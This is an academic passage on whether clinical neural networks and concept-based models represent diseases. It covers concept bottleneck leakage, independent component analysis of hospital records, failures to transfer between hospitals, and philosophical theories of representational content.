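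A bottleneck also lets a radiologist correct a concept's value and see the prediction change. If the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, the radiologist can set the bone spur value to zero, and the model will recalculate its prediction without the spur. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a multi-task network, which predicts the concepts and the outcome side by side. Its concept values may be just as accurate, but correcting them doesn't change the predicted outcome, because the network doesn't use them to calculate it.

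### Concept leakage

Even when a prediction depends only on the concept values, those values can carry extra information. Suppose a unit for a high troponin result gives 0.99 for men whose result was high and 0.91 for women. Both values round to "yes", so the unit gets every patient right. But the next layer can recover the patient's sex from the difference. This is concept leakage. (Clinical researchers also use "leakage" for inputs that nobody would know at the time of the prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that a node for the hospital visit in an earlier version had included the total length of the stay in intensive care.)

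*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) drew attention to the problem in networks that learn the concepts and the outcome together. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it also occurs in networks that learn the concepts first, without any information about the outcome.

In one experiment, researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to judge whether each remaining image was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The right answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. Since the right answers were the same for every image, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities varied with how much each image resembled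 a 4 or a 5, so they carried information about which digit it was.

Leakage gets worse when the designer omits a concept that the task needs. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities and trained a network to predict whether at least two of them were positive. The bottleneck had units for only the first two. Knowing whether those two are positive allows an AUC of 0.875 at best, yet the network reached 0.999. Each of the two units also predicted whether the third quantity was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75. The units matched their labels but also carried information about the missing concept, which the network used in its predictions.

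Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain how this could harm a patient. In their example, a model uses a biopsy to estimate concepts such as the tumour's grade, then recommends a cancer treatment based on those concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training may therefore lead the model to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the model's estimate of spread.

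Some of the extra detail in a concept value is legitimate. A value of 0.6 for pneumonia can mean that the evidence is weak, and a good prediction should take that into account. But a single number can't separate uncertainty about pneumonia from information about something else, and the next layer will use either if it improves the prediction.

### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts don't help predict the outcome. The networks were highly accurate with graded values, but rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, as it should. Parisini and colleagues go further, arguing that a model with yes-or-no concepts and independent training has no leakage by definition, since f learns only from the true labels.

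Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding. They found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. Ten yes-or-no answers can divide patients into 1,024 groups, so even accurate answers may together reveal much more than any single label describes. The two positions are compatible, because rounding and independent training prevent a unit from carrying more than its label but don't prevent f from combining several labels in a way the designer never considered.

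Another proposal is to add unlabelled units to hold the information that the labelled ones leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces this proposal to the idea that bottlenecks leak because they are too small. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three quantities, an extra unit didn't reliably represent the missing quantity, and the labelled units still leaked. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated didn't stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

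Designers could also look for the missing concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method that proposes several sets of concepts for the same data and lets an expert choose among them. On health records, it found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance, without using labels for them. Because several sets were predictive, the data did not single out the one that the expert prefers.

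### The cost in hospital notes

Strict bottlenecks can be much less accurate on hospital notes than on knees. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) predicted 50 common diagnosis codes from the discharge summaries of 113,918 hospital admissions, using 160 concepts such as fever, sepsis and insulin. A strict bottleneck had an average F-score of 0.164 across the codes, compared with 0.712 for their own design and 0.711 for the best ordinary model. They trained each model only once, and using a fixed cut-off for every code may have exaggerated the gap. But the strict bottleneck's AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also far lower, at 0.699 against 0.942.

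Their design avoids the loss by keeping the displayed concept scores out of the diagnosis. It searches the note once for each concept, averages the results into 768 numbers, and predicts the codes from an adjusted version of those numbers. A separate part of the network produces the displayed scores. If a clinician changed "fever" from 0.9 to 0, the diagnosis would stay the same, as in Koh and colleagues' multi-task network.

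Sved and Lu offer other evidence that the concepts matter. When they hid the words for the concepts most closely associated with a diagnosis, the predicted probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. But hiding "insulin" would probably make any competent model less confident about diabetes. When they removed the search for concepts from the network, the average F-score fell only to 0.689, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the search. They acknowledge they have not shown that each search detects the concept it is named after.

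### Adding concepts from the notes

Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to improve accuracy and reduce leakage together. They studied acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients. Their basic model had 14 concepts, mostly scores for how badly an organ was failing. They then had a language model answer eight more questions from the patients' notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia, and they gave the answers directly to f.

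On 50 new patients, the share of ARDS cases that the model identified rose from 0.57 to 0.95. However, one of the eight questions was whether the notes gave an overall impression of ARDS. The answer to that question comes close to giving the model the diagnosis, because the expert who decided which patients had ARDS had also read the notes.

The evidence on leakage is mixed. Narain and colleagues used two scores from Parisini and colleagues' work, one for extra information in each concept about the outcome and one for extra information about the other concepts. Averaged over the 14 original concepts, the score for other concepts fell from about 0.015 to 0.010, but the score for the outcome rose from about 0.012 to 0.020. They consider the rise immaterial and conclude that leakage fell. They also cite a near tripling of the mutual information between the predicted and true diagnoses, but that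 measures the accuracy of the predictions, which leakage can also increase.

They took patients whom a model had misclassified and replaced several concept values with either the patient's true values or the average for the training patients.

| Model | Replacement | Missed ARDS cases corrected | False alarms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | true values | 24 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| Basic | averages | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
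| With concepts from notes | true values | 18 of 22 | 45 of 55 |
| With concepts from notes | averages | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 |

If a model uses a concept in its stated sense, the patient's true value should help more than an average that ignores the patient. In the basic model, using the true value instead of the average made almost no difference. The test included only patients whom the model had got wrong, so any edit that moved the predictions could correct some errors but not create new ones. In the model with concepts from the notes, true values corrected many more false alarms than averages did, which is better evidence that it uses at least some of its concepts in their stated sense.

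Even a unit that matched its label perfectly, in a network that used it for nothing else, would refer to whatever the label stands for. Narain and colleagues' kidney concept is a score that doctors calculate from creatinine and urine output, and the network receives both measurements as inputs. Sved and Lu labelled a concept as present when the discharge summary contained a particular word and the writer hadn't denied it. A perfect "sepsis" unit in their network would indicate that the summary mentions sepsis without denying it.

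## Whether the mapping can reach causes

The "sepsis" concept in Sved and Lu's network depends on what a doctor wrote in the discharge summary, but doctors care about the infection itself and what treating it would do. A unit could relate to a cause of disease in three ways. It could correlate with the cause, so that its value tends to be higher in patients who have it. It could stand for the cause, so that a high value for a patient without it is a mistake. Or the network could encode the effect of an intervention, so that when the unit's value is lowered, the network predicts the patient's risk after a doctor has removed the cause.

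Suppose a network predicts lung cancer using a unit that responds to tobacco-stained fingers. The unit correlates with smoking, and on some theories of content it might stand for smoking. But if a nurse scrubs the patient's fingers clean, the predicted risk falls while the real risk stays the same. A hospital that asks whether it can safely send pneumonia patients with asthma home is also asking about an intervention.

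### Insomnia and depression

Of 100 invented patients, 20 have both insomnia and depression, 10 have only insomnia, 10 have only depression, and 60 have neither. Insomnia predicts depression well, since 67% of patients with insomnia are depressed (20 of 30), compared with 14% of the others (10 of 70). A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and at least three such graphs would produce exactly these records.

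| Causal graph | How it produces the records | Depression if a treatment cured all insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| insomnia → depression | 30% have insomnia, which raises the chance of depression from 14% to 67% | 14% |
| depression → insomnia | 30% have depression, which raises the chance of insomnia from 14% to 67% | 30% |
| insomnia ← chronic pain → depression | 45% have unrecorded chronic pain; two-thirds of them get insomnia and, independently, two-thirds get depression; nobody else gets either | 30% |

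A network that predicts depression from insomnia reaches its lowest possible loss when it outputs 67% and 14%, whichever of the three graphs is correct. Its weights can be identical in each case, so nobody can tell from them what curing insomnia would do. Data from more patients would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't show which graph is correct. Statisticians call such graphs observationally equivalent.

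Dates help a little, because if insomnia always came first, depression can't have caused it. But chronic pain could still have caused both. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn et al., 2026) relates such problems to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which places questions about association below questions about intervention. Data that answer questions about association generally don't determine the answers to questions about intervention.

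### Unmixing independent sources

Researchers can sometimes choose between such graphs by making stronger assumptions about how the data arose. They often start with the model x = f(s), where x is the list of recorded values, s is a list of hidden sources, and f is the function that mixes them. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. In standard ICA, f is linear, so each recorded value is a weighted sum of the sources. This is written x = As, where A is a table of weights.

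For example, suppose two sources are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the record contains only their sum and their difference:

| s₁ | s₂ | x₁ = s₁ + s₂ | x₂ = s₁ − s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, but they aren't independent, because x₂ must be 0 whenever x₁ is 2. ICA searches for weighted sums of x₁ and x₂ that are independent. Here (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 qualify, and they are the original sources. ICA can't determine the order of the sources or their scale, since doubling a source and halving its weights in A gives the same data. These are the same harmless ambiguities as reordering and rescaling hidden units, except that ICA also can't determine the sign of each source.

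The method fails if both sources follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. A plot of two independent Gaussian sources with equal spread is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Every rotated pair of sources is also independent, so the method cannot identify the original pair from the data.

Independence can also distinguish a cause from its effect. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl and Lasko, 2022) uses a model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own error term. The error terms are independent and non-Gaussian, and the graph has no loops. With the same two sources, let y₁ = s₁ and y₂ = y₁ + s₂, so that y₁ causes y₂. Predicting y₂ from y₁ leaves an error of s₂, which is independent of y₁. The best straight-line prediction of y₁ from y₂ is y₂/2, which leaves an error of (s₁ − s₂)/2. That error is always 0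 when y₂ is 2 and never 0 when y₂ is 0. The error depends on the predictor only when we predict the cause from the effect, so we can tell which variable is the cause.

This method wouldn't settle the case of insomnia and depression. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum plus an independent error, which a yes-or-no condition isn't, and that there is no unrecorded common cause, such as chronic pain.

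### Sources mixed by an arbitrary function

Nothing guarantees that diseases combine in a record as weighted sums, and neural networks can represent much more complicated functions. If f can be any reversible function, independence no longer picks out the sources. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) traces this result to a 1999 paper by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen. One can see why by constructing a rival pair of sources:

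1. Stretch or compress the scale of each source separately until both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Changing them one at a time keeps them independent.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. As with the round cloud, these are independent too.
3. Change f so that it first undoes the rotation and the stretching. It then produces exactly the same records from t₁ and t₂.

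If s₁ is the severity of a patient's heart disease and s₂ that of their lung disease, then t₁ measures how ill the patient is overall and t₂ measures which organ is worse. A patient with a value of 1 for both diseases has t₁ = 1.41 and t₂ = 0. Treating the heart changes both t₁ and t₂, so neither represents a single target for treatment. Yet even unlimited data of this kind would give no reason to prefer s₁ and s₂ to t₁ and t₂.

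*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* (Lasko, Stead and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Francesco Locatello and colleagues for the general conclusion that observations alone can't recover the sources if both the mixing functions and the distributions of the sources are arbitrary. Autoencoders such as Deep Patient learn to reproduce records. Even if one did so perfectly with independent units, those units might therefore be t₁ and t₂ rather than anything a doctor would call a disease.

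### Clinics, dates and interventions

Extra information about each patient, such as which clinic they attended, can rule out the rival sources. Suppose the heart and lung values each have a variance of 1 at a general clinic, while at a heart clinic the heart value has a variance of 4 and the lung value still has a variance of 1. At the heart clinic, t₁ and t₂ then have a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the heart and lung pair is independent at both clinics.

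The name of the clinic is an auxiliary variable here. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), by Khemakhem and colleagues, connects this approach to deep generative models and describes methods that recover the sources up to trivial transformations. Time can also serve as the auxiliary variable if the spread of a source changes from one period to another. Both cases require the sources to change while f stays the same. If the heart clinic also records its patients differently, f has changed too, and the argument no longer holds.

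Causal representation learning does not assume that the hidden variables are independent, which suits medicine because diseases cause other diseases. It tries to recover both the hidden variables and the causal links between them, often by comparing environments in which different parts of the causal system have changed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that data from d environments are enough to identify d hidden variables, up to a stated ambiguity. Applying this theorem to 2,000 hidden variables would require 2,000 suitably different environments. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

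Other results set conditions on what the record contains instead of using environments. For hidden causes with distinct states, one condition in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) is roughly that each cause has two recorded items that depend on it alone. This is easier to meet when the record has more items. Troponin depends almost only on heart damage, but fever has many causes.

A theorem's assumptions can also exclude the main difficulty. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) offers a theorem for medical signals, based on predictions that stay the same across environments. The theorem assumes that the disease is the only common cause of the signal and the outcome, and that the way hospitals acquire the signal is independent of the disease. The second assumption could be reasonable for a scanner that every patient passes through, but it is not reasonable for blood tests, since doctors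 decide which to order by judging how ill the patient is.

### Two thousand sources

The most extensive attempts to find hidden causes in hospital records come from Thomas Lasko and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, who applied independent component analysis to clinical data. *Latent physiological factors of complex human diseases revealed by independent component analysis* had already used the method on the laboratory results of children with five diseases.

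Lasko and Mesa (2019), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery via Probabilistic Independence*, extracted 500 sources from 30,000 records of patients with signs of liver disease. A domain expert recognised about 80–90% of them as patterns of a specific disease. A model that used the sources to predict a liver cancer code exactly ten years later had an AUC of 0.76, and its most important sources matched the known risk factors in order. Lasko and Mesa wrote that the findings "suggest (but do not prove)" a correspondence to disease mechanisms.

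For the 2025 study, Lasko and colleagues used 269,099 records of patients with lung disease. They converted 9,195 variables, including laboratory results, billing codes and drugs, into continuous curves, then sampled the curves at 630,000 random times. ICA separated these samples into 2,000 sources, a number limited by computing resources. Each source has a signature, which lists how much each recorded variable changes when the source rises by one unit. A patient's value for a source is a weighted sum of the recorded variables, so ICA amounts to a one-layer network without ReLU, with weights chosen to make the sources independent rather than to predict a target.

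They tested the sources on 13,252 patients with a lung nodule, a spot that might be cancer. A model predicted from the sources whether the nodule would turn out to be malignant, using only information recorded up to its discovery. The AUC was 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the same kind of model using the original variables, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

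The sources matched 12 of the 13 malignant causes on a published list, but only 7 of the 23 benign ones. Many of the missing benign causes are rare, and doctors often don't investigate why a harmless nodule appeared. The 12 matches are slightly less impressive than they sound, because four are types of lung cancer that share the same three sources. Those sources distinguish the cancer's location rather than its cell type.

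A match also doesn't mean that the model treated the source as an important cause. The highest-ranked breast cancer source was 183rd in importance. Lasko and colleagues therefore examined the 20 most important sources in each direction separately:

| Evidence that the source is a cause | Malignant nodules | Benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| On the published list | 6 | 6 |
| At least moderate support in other research | 7 | 7 |
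| Weak or mixed support | 3 | 4 |
| No support found | 4 | 3 |

This is good evidence that many sources correlate with real causes, especially since ICA received no information about which conditions cause nodules. The evidence that the model predicts the effects of interventions is much weaker. Nobody tested this by removing a source from a patient, and three types of prediction model gave different estimates of the sources' effects. The estimated effects were also small. Averaged over repeated training runs, no source raised any test patient's probability of cancer by more than 0.03.

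### Hospital habits as sources

Source 1622, the fifth most important for malignant nodules, had a signature that looked like a lung nodule but tracked the length of the patient's record. Lasko and colleagues think it probably represents the hospital's workflow. Another important source consisted mostly of patients whose race nobody had recorded. Lasko and colleagues also warn that sources which divide breast cancer or rheumatoid arthritis by treatment may reflect doctors' preferences rather than different mechanisms of disease.

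We should expect ICA to find non-biological sources even if it works perfectly. It separates independent influences on the record, and a billing practice can be as independent of a patient's other conditions as a tumour is. A doctor therefore has to judge from a source's signature whether it is biological, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

A subtler problem is that the lung cancer sources had positive values for patients with lung cancer in the records used for ICA, but among the patients with nodules, negative values predicted malignancy. The patients with nodules had no history of cancer and so no cancer codes. Lasko and colleagues found that a record matching a cancer signature perfectly except for the missing codes had a negative value. Patients who later developed lung cancer also mostly had negative values, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model had detected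 undiagnosed cancer.

That would be a valuable discovery, but it weakens the claim that the source stands for the tumour. If it did, its value shouldn't change sign when a doctor enters a code. A defender could reply that each value depends on all 2,000 signatures together, so a combination of sources may track the tumour more consistently than any single source.

### Why models fail at other hospitals

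A model that captured the causes of disease should work at any hospital, because a heart attack damages the heart in the same way everywhere. But many clinical models perform worse at a new hospital. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) traces the problem back to a statistical model for diagnosis that Homer Warner built in 1961, which failed on outside data.

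They attribute some failures to avoidable mistakes, such as overfitting or defining the outcome differently, and others to local practice. For example, a model can learn what it means when a particular physician orders a test. They object to calling this cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why.

They propose dividing the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, estimates the hidden causes and effects of disease from the local records. A disease model then makes predictions from those estimates alone, and every hospital can share it. They think the simpler approach of removing all the patterns that differ between hospitals would discard too much useful information.

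Their best example is a system that uses retinal scans to decide which patients need a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. The system first labelled the layers of tissue and then made a decision from the labels. Retraining only the labelling part reduced the error on the new scanner to 3%. This worked because the researchers already knew what the hidden variables were and could label them by hand, which nobody can do for 2,000 unnamed sources. (Lasko, Strobl and Stead also cite Lasko and Mesa's study, but describe it as using 2,000 hidden variables to predict liver transplants, whereas the original reports 500 and liver cancer.)

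Some models predict well across sites. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, three models each had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.80 at all three Dutch organisations that tested them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model of deaths from cirrhosis, developed at 115 centres, that reached an AUC of 0.859 among 28,670 American veterans. But *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that predictions were generally worse at other hospitals, and that correcting for differences in the patients' recorded characteristics helped little.

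### Different patients or different care

It is tempting to treat success at a new hospital as evidence that a model has learned biology, and failure as evidence that it hasn't. Shahin and colleagues show that neither inference is safe. In their example, a model flags patients at high risk of sepsis at two hospitals. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die within 30 days at hospital 1 and 77.3% at hospital 2. (They chose unrealistically high death rates to keep the arithmetic simple.) Two explanations produce exactly the same records:

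| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, hospitals 1 and 2 | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Patients the flag gets wrong | 10% | none |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from hospital 1 to hospital 2 | none | risk rises by 9.6 points |

In the first explanation, sepsis is equally dangerous at both hospitals but more common at hospital 2, so a larger share of the flagged patients there have it. In the second, the flag is always right and the hospitals' care differs. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap in deaths, but even millions wouldn't be enough to determine which explanation is correct.

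Conversely, flagged patients could die at the same rate everywhere because differences between the hospitals happen to cancel out. Shahin and colleagues concede that exact cancellation would be unusual, so agreement between hospitals makes a shared mechanism more plausible without proving it. Similarly, Delphi-2M's success in Denmark doesn't establish that any of its units stand for a disease process.

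Additional measurements can settle the question. If every patient at both hospitals had a routine test that identified sepsis perfectly, researchers could compare deaths among the patients who really had it. Two imperfect tests would also be enough if their error rates were the same at both hospitals, their errors were independent, and sepsis was more common at one hospital. These assumptions concern laboratory tests rather than hospital care, so laboratory scientists can investigate them. But two tests that respond to inflammation would probably make some of their errors in the same patients.

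### How well hospital records fit the assumptions

The assumption that the sources are non-Gaussian is the easiest of these to accept. Most patients don't have most diseases, so a disease source is typically near zero for nearly everyone and large for a few, which is far from a bell curve.

Independence is more doubtful, since diseases cause each other. Lasko and colleagues therefore give every disease a hidden cause of its own, separate from the diseases that lead to it. Clogged arteries contribute to heart attacks, for example, but a heart attack also has causes that clogged arteries don't explain. This makes independence more plausible as long as the record includes the causes that diseases share. Smoking causes both lung and bladder cancer, but many records describe it poorly. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that their bladder cancer source may partly reflect smoking, and they list genes,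 environment and social conditions as other possible confounders.

Their method assumes there are no causal loops, but treatment creates them. Glucose and insulin treatment each affect the other, and measuring both at one moment can't separate the two effects. Strobl and Lasko's theorem about root causes also assumes that the diagnosis has no effect on the other variables, but a diagnosis usually leads to more tests and drugs. Cutting off the data when the nodule is discovered helps with this problem when predicting cancer, but ICA had learned the signatures from records that continued after diagnosis and treatment.

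Tests that nobody ordered are another difficulty. Lasko and colleagues gave patients who never had a test the population's median result, which makes them look average. Shahin and colleagues prove that, if a doctor's decision to order a test can depend on the quantity it measures, the records don't determine how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. Using the median is therefore an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

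Comparing hospitals rarely provides the clean changes of environment that the theorems require. A second hospital usually has different patients, treatments and recording habits, so the sources and f change together. A better comparison would be between records from before and after a known date on which one hospital changed a single rule, such as when to order troponin. If the hospital introduced the rule in randomly chosen wards first, researchers could compare wards with and without it, which would separate the effect of ordering from the patients' condition. Shahin and colleagues recommend looking for changes of this kind.

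### When approximate recovery is enough

Medicine arguably doesn't need perfect recovery. Lasko, Strobl and Stead require only that the estimates of the hidden variables be accurate enough, and they expect large numbers of recorded variables to make this achievable. In the sepsis example, if the flag were wrong for 2% of patients instead of 10%, with the same patients and the same danger from sepsis, the gap in deaths between the two hospitals would shrink from 9.6 points to 2.2. A shared disease model with an error of that size could still be useful for many purposes.

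*DISCERN* (2026) lowers the requirement in another way, by aiming to identify only the evidence about one unobserved state of the patient rather than every hidden variable. That may be enough for a clinical prediction, and it requires fewer claims about what each part of the network represents.

However, approximate recovery requires estimates that are close to the right variables. In the heart and lung example, overall illness has a correlation of 0.71 with both the heart value and the lung value. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of overall illness more precise, but overall illness would be no closer to either disease.

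Researchers also need to measure the size of the error independently. In the sepsis example, Shahin and colleagues calculate that differences between the hospitals' patients can explain the whole gap only if the flag is wrong at least 6.3% of the time. If doctors carefully reviewed a sample of patients and found an error rate of 2%, the explanation that sepsis is equally dangerous at both hospitals would fail, provided that the flag's error rate is the same at both hospitals and the same for patients with and without sepsis.

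## Whether the question is well posed

Even if a feature tracked a disease accurately at every hospital, it would still be unclear whether the feature stands for the disease, for the entries that record it, or for nothing. This is partly because "represent" has two senses, which Duede distinguishes. In the functional sense, an internal state represents if it performs a function in the system, such as affecting behaviour or helping to reach a goal. In the relational sense, a part of a model represents if it corresponds to part of the model's target, for example by resembling or denoting it.

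Duede thinks it is trivially true that networks represent in the functional sense. His doubts about hidden units concern only the relational sense, which a semantic mapping needs.

He classes trained networks with highly idealised scientific models. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with a lattice gas, in which time moves in steps and everything sits on a two-dimensional grid. The model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow with little computation, so it has a real target, but interpreting it part by part would lead to false conclusions about what fluids consist of. The comparison is limited because physicists know which parts of a lattice gas are fictions, having put them there, whereas nobody knows in advance which parts of a clinical network, if any, accurately represent the patient.

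### Humphreys on representational opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had a different reason for pessimism, which Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if that person, by nature, cannot know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. He later applied the idea to the representations in deep networks. These are distributed over many units and are implicit, meaning that one has to infer what they refer to, and the methods for doing so are often unknown. Humphreys thought that some of them might refer to aspects of reality that people cannot interpret.

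On this view, a hidden unit may have a definite referent that nobody can find. Duede goes further and sees no good reason to think the referent exists, so in Hadamard's terms he questions whether the problem has a solution. Humphreys questions whether people could recognise one. Sparse autoencoders now supply some of the inferences that Humphreys found missing, but their features change with the random seed, so they have not removed the opacity.

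### Harding's criteria

The three conditions that h₂ met at the start (information, use and possible misrepresentation) come from Jacqueline Harding's 2023 work. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), she wanted to know when a probe has found a language model's internal representation of a linguistic property, such as grammatical number.

The criteria make the functional sense of representation precise enough to test, but they also make it relative to a task. The same activations could represent kidney function when a network predicts dialysis but not when it predicts length of stay. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that relativity to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations.

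The condition about misrepresentation is the most disputed. Harding included it because representation should explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the condition as a requirement on a good theory of content, not as something that helps determine content.

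For clinical networks, the criteria are most useful for ruling out candidates, such as a unit that records the patient's sex but has a weight of 0 in the score. They don't determine whether h₂ refers to a high troponin entry or a damaged heart, since h₂ meets all three conditions for either.

### One feature and four candidates

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict heart attacks, and one feature, T, is active exactly when the record contains a high troponin result. Later layers use T to raise the predicted risk. The candidates for its referent are the entry, the condition of the heart, the doctor's suspicion and the care that follows, and the risk of a heart attack. These invented figures show how closely each might go with T:

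| | Share of patients with T active who have it | Share of patients who have it in whom T is active |
|---|---|---|
| "High" entry in the record | 100% | 100% |
| Damaged heart muscle | 95% | 80% |
| A doctor who suspects a heart attack and acts | 85% | 30% |
| Heart attack | 60% | 90% |

Theories of content differ over which of these facts matter, and over whether facts about the network's past matter as well.

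### Dretske and information

Smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links this idea to probes, which measure what information a network's activations carry. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal, it is certain to be the case. Only one of the four candidates, the entry, meets this definition. T also carries the information that someone ordered the test, because a result requires an order, but Dretske took a signal's content to be the most specific information it carries.

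If carrying information requires certainty, T can carry only true information, and if its content is the information it carries, T can never misrepresent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that looser notions of information avoid this problem. For example, T could carry information about whatever it makes more probable. All four candidates would then qualify to some degree, and the entry would still come first on both measures in the table.

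In 1986, Dretske proposed a way for an internal state to refer to the more distant candidates. If an animal can detect a predator by sight, sound or smell, its alarm state indicates the predator common to all three signals rather than any one of them. Similarly, if T responded to abnormal ECGs and scans as well as high troponin entries, the heart would be a better candidate than any single entry. But "a high troponin entry, or an abnormal ECG, or an abnormal scan" would still fit T perfectly. Dretske answered that an animal can keep learning new signs of the predator, so no fixed list of signs fits its state permanently. A network whose weights no longer change can't learn new signs, so the list remains a rival candidate to the heart.

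Neuroscientists face the same problem when several properties occur together. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that a brain area that responds to a natural scene on a screen could be detecting scenes, edges, or images on computer screens. One solution is to fit a regression that includes all the candidates and estimates the separate contribution of each. Researchers could do this for T if they had independent measurements of the heart and of the doctors' suspicions. However, the regression can compare only the candidates included in it. For T, it would again favour the entry.

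On informational theories, training matters because it produces the correlation, and designers matter because they choose the records, but the designers' intentions make no difference. The theories also do not determine which of two things a node refers to when the two always occur together. In the data for Curiosity-0826-4B, every laboratory result has a specimen marker, so no correlation could distinguish "high result" from "high result with a specimen marker".

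### What training kept T for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but evolution preserved hearts because they pump. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed and Karen Neander and others elaborated, use this idea of function to determine content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because function can separate the relation that fixes content from accidental correlations, so a state doesn't have to represent everything that causes it.

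Even so, the theories can disagree about simple cases. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing, which is usually a fly. On Millikan's theory, the frog's internal state represents food, because it helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food. On Neander's theory, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things.

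For T, gradient descent plays the role of evolution, and it strengthened T because T lowered the loss. T did so in patients whose hearts were damaged. When the laboratory mixed up two samples and T was active for a patient with a healthy heart, T raised the predicted risk and increased the loss. On a theory like Millikan's, T therefore stands for a damaged heart, and the mixed-up sample makes it misrepresent the patient. On Neander's version, T would more likely stand for something closer to the input, such as the high result.

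But the loss depends on the recorded outcome, so a patient who had a painless heart attack at home and was never diagnosed counts as not having had a heart attack. This creates a new ambiguity, because training could equally well have kept T for indicating "heart damage" or "heart damage that a doctor goes on to diagnose".

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises two general doubts about applying such theories to networks. First, it is unclear whether training is the kind of learning that can give a state a function. Second, even if it is, someone has to show that training favoured the state because of something in the world, and not merely because of a human description of it. The patient with the undiagnosed heart attack is a clinical example of the second doubt.

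Two physically identical networks can also differ in what they refer to if their histories differ. A standard objection to teleosemantics imagines Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that on classical teleosemantics, the copy's internal states have no content because they have no evolutionary history. By the same reasoning, a weight file that matched the hospital's network by accident would refer to nothing until it acquired a history of its own. Network A has no training history either, because its designer chose its weights. Later versions of the theory, such as Nicholas Shea's, allow functions to come from learning or design as well as evolution, so h₂ could get its function from its designer.

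In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) treats patterns of activation across a layer, rather than single nodes, as a deep network's vehicles of representation, because those patterns connect with the task the network was trained to do. The useful correlation is with the heart if the task is to find heart attacks, but with doctors' suspicion of heart trouble if the task is to predict which patients they will refer to a cardiologist. Two hospitals could therefore train networks with nearly identical features that stand for different things.

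On these theories, a part must have a settled use before it can have content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents within a system that is already organised, but not how a system first comes to represent anything. Applied to T, such a theory could specify what the feature stands for after training, but not the step at which it began to stand for something.

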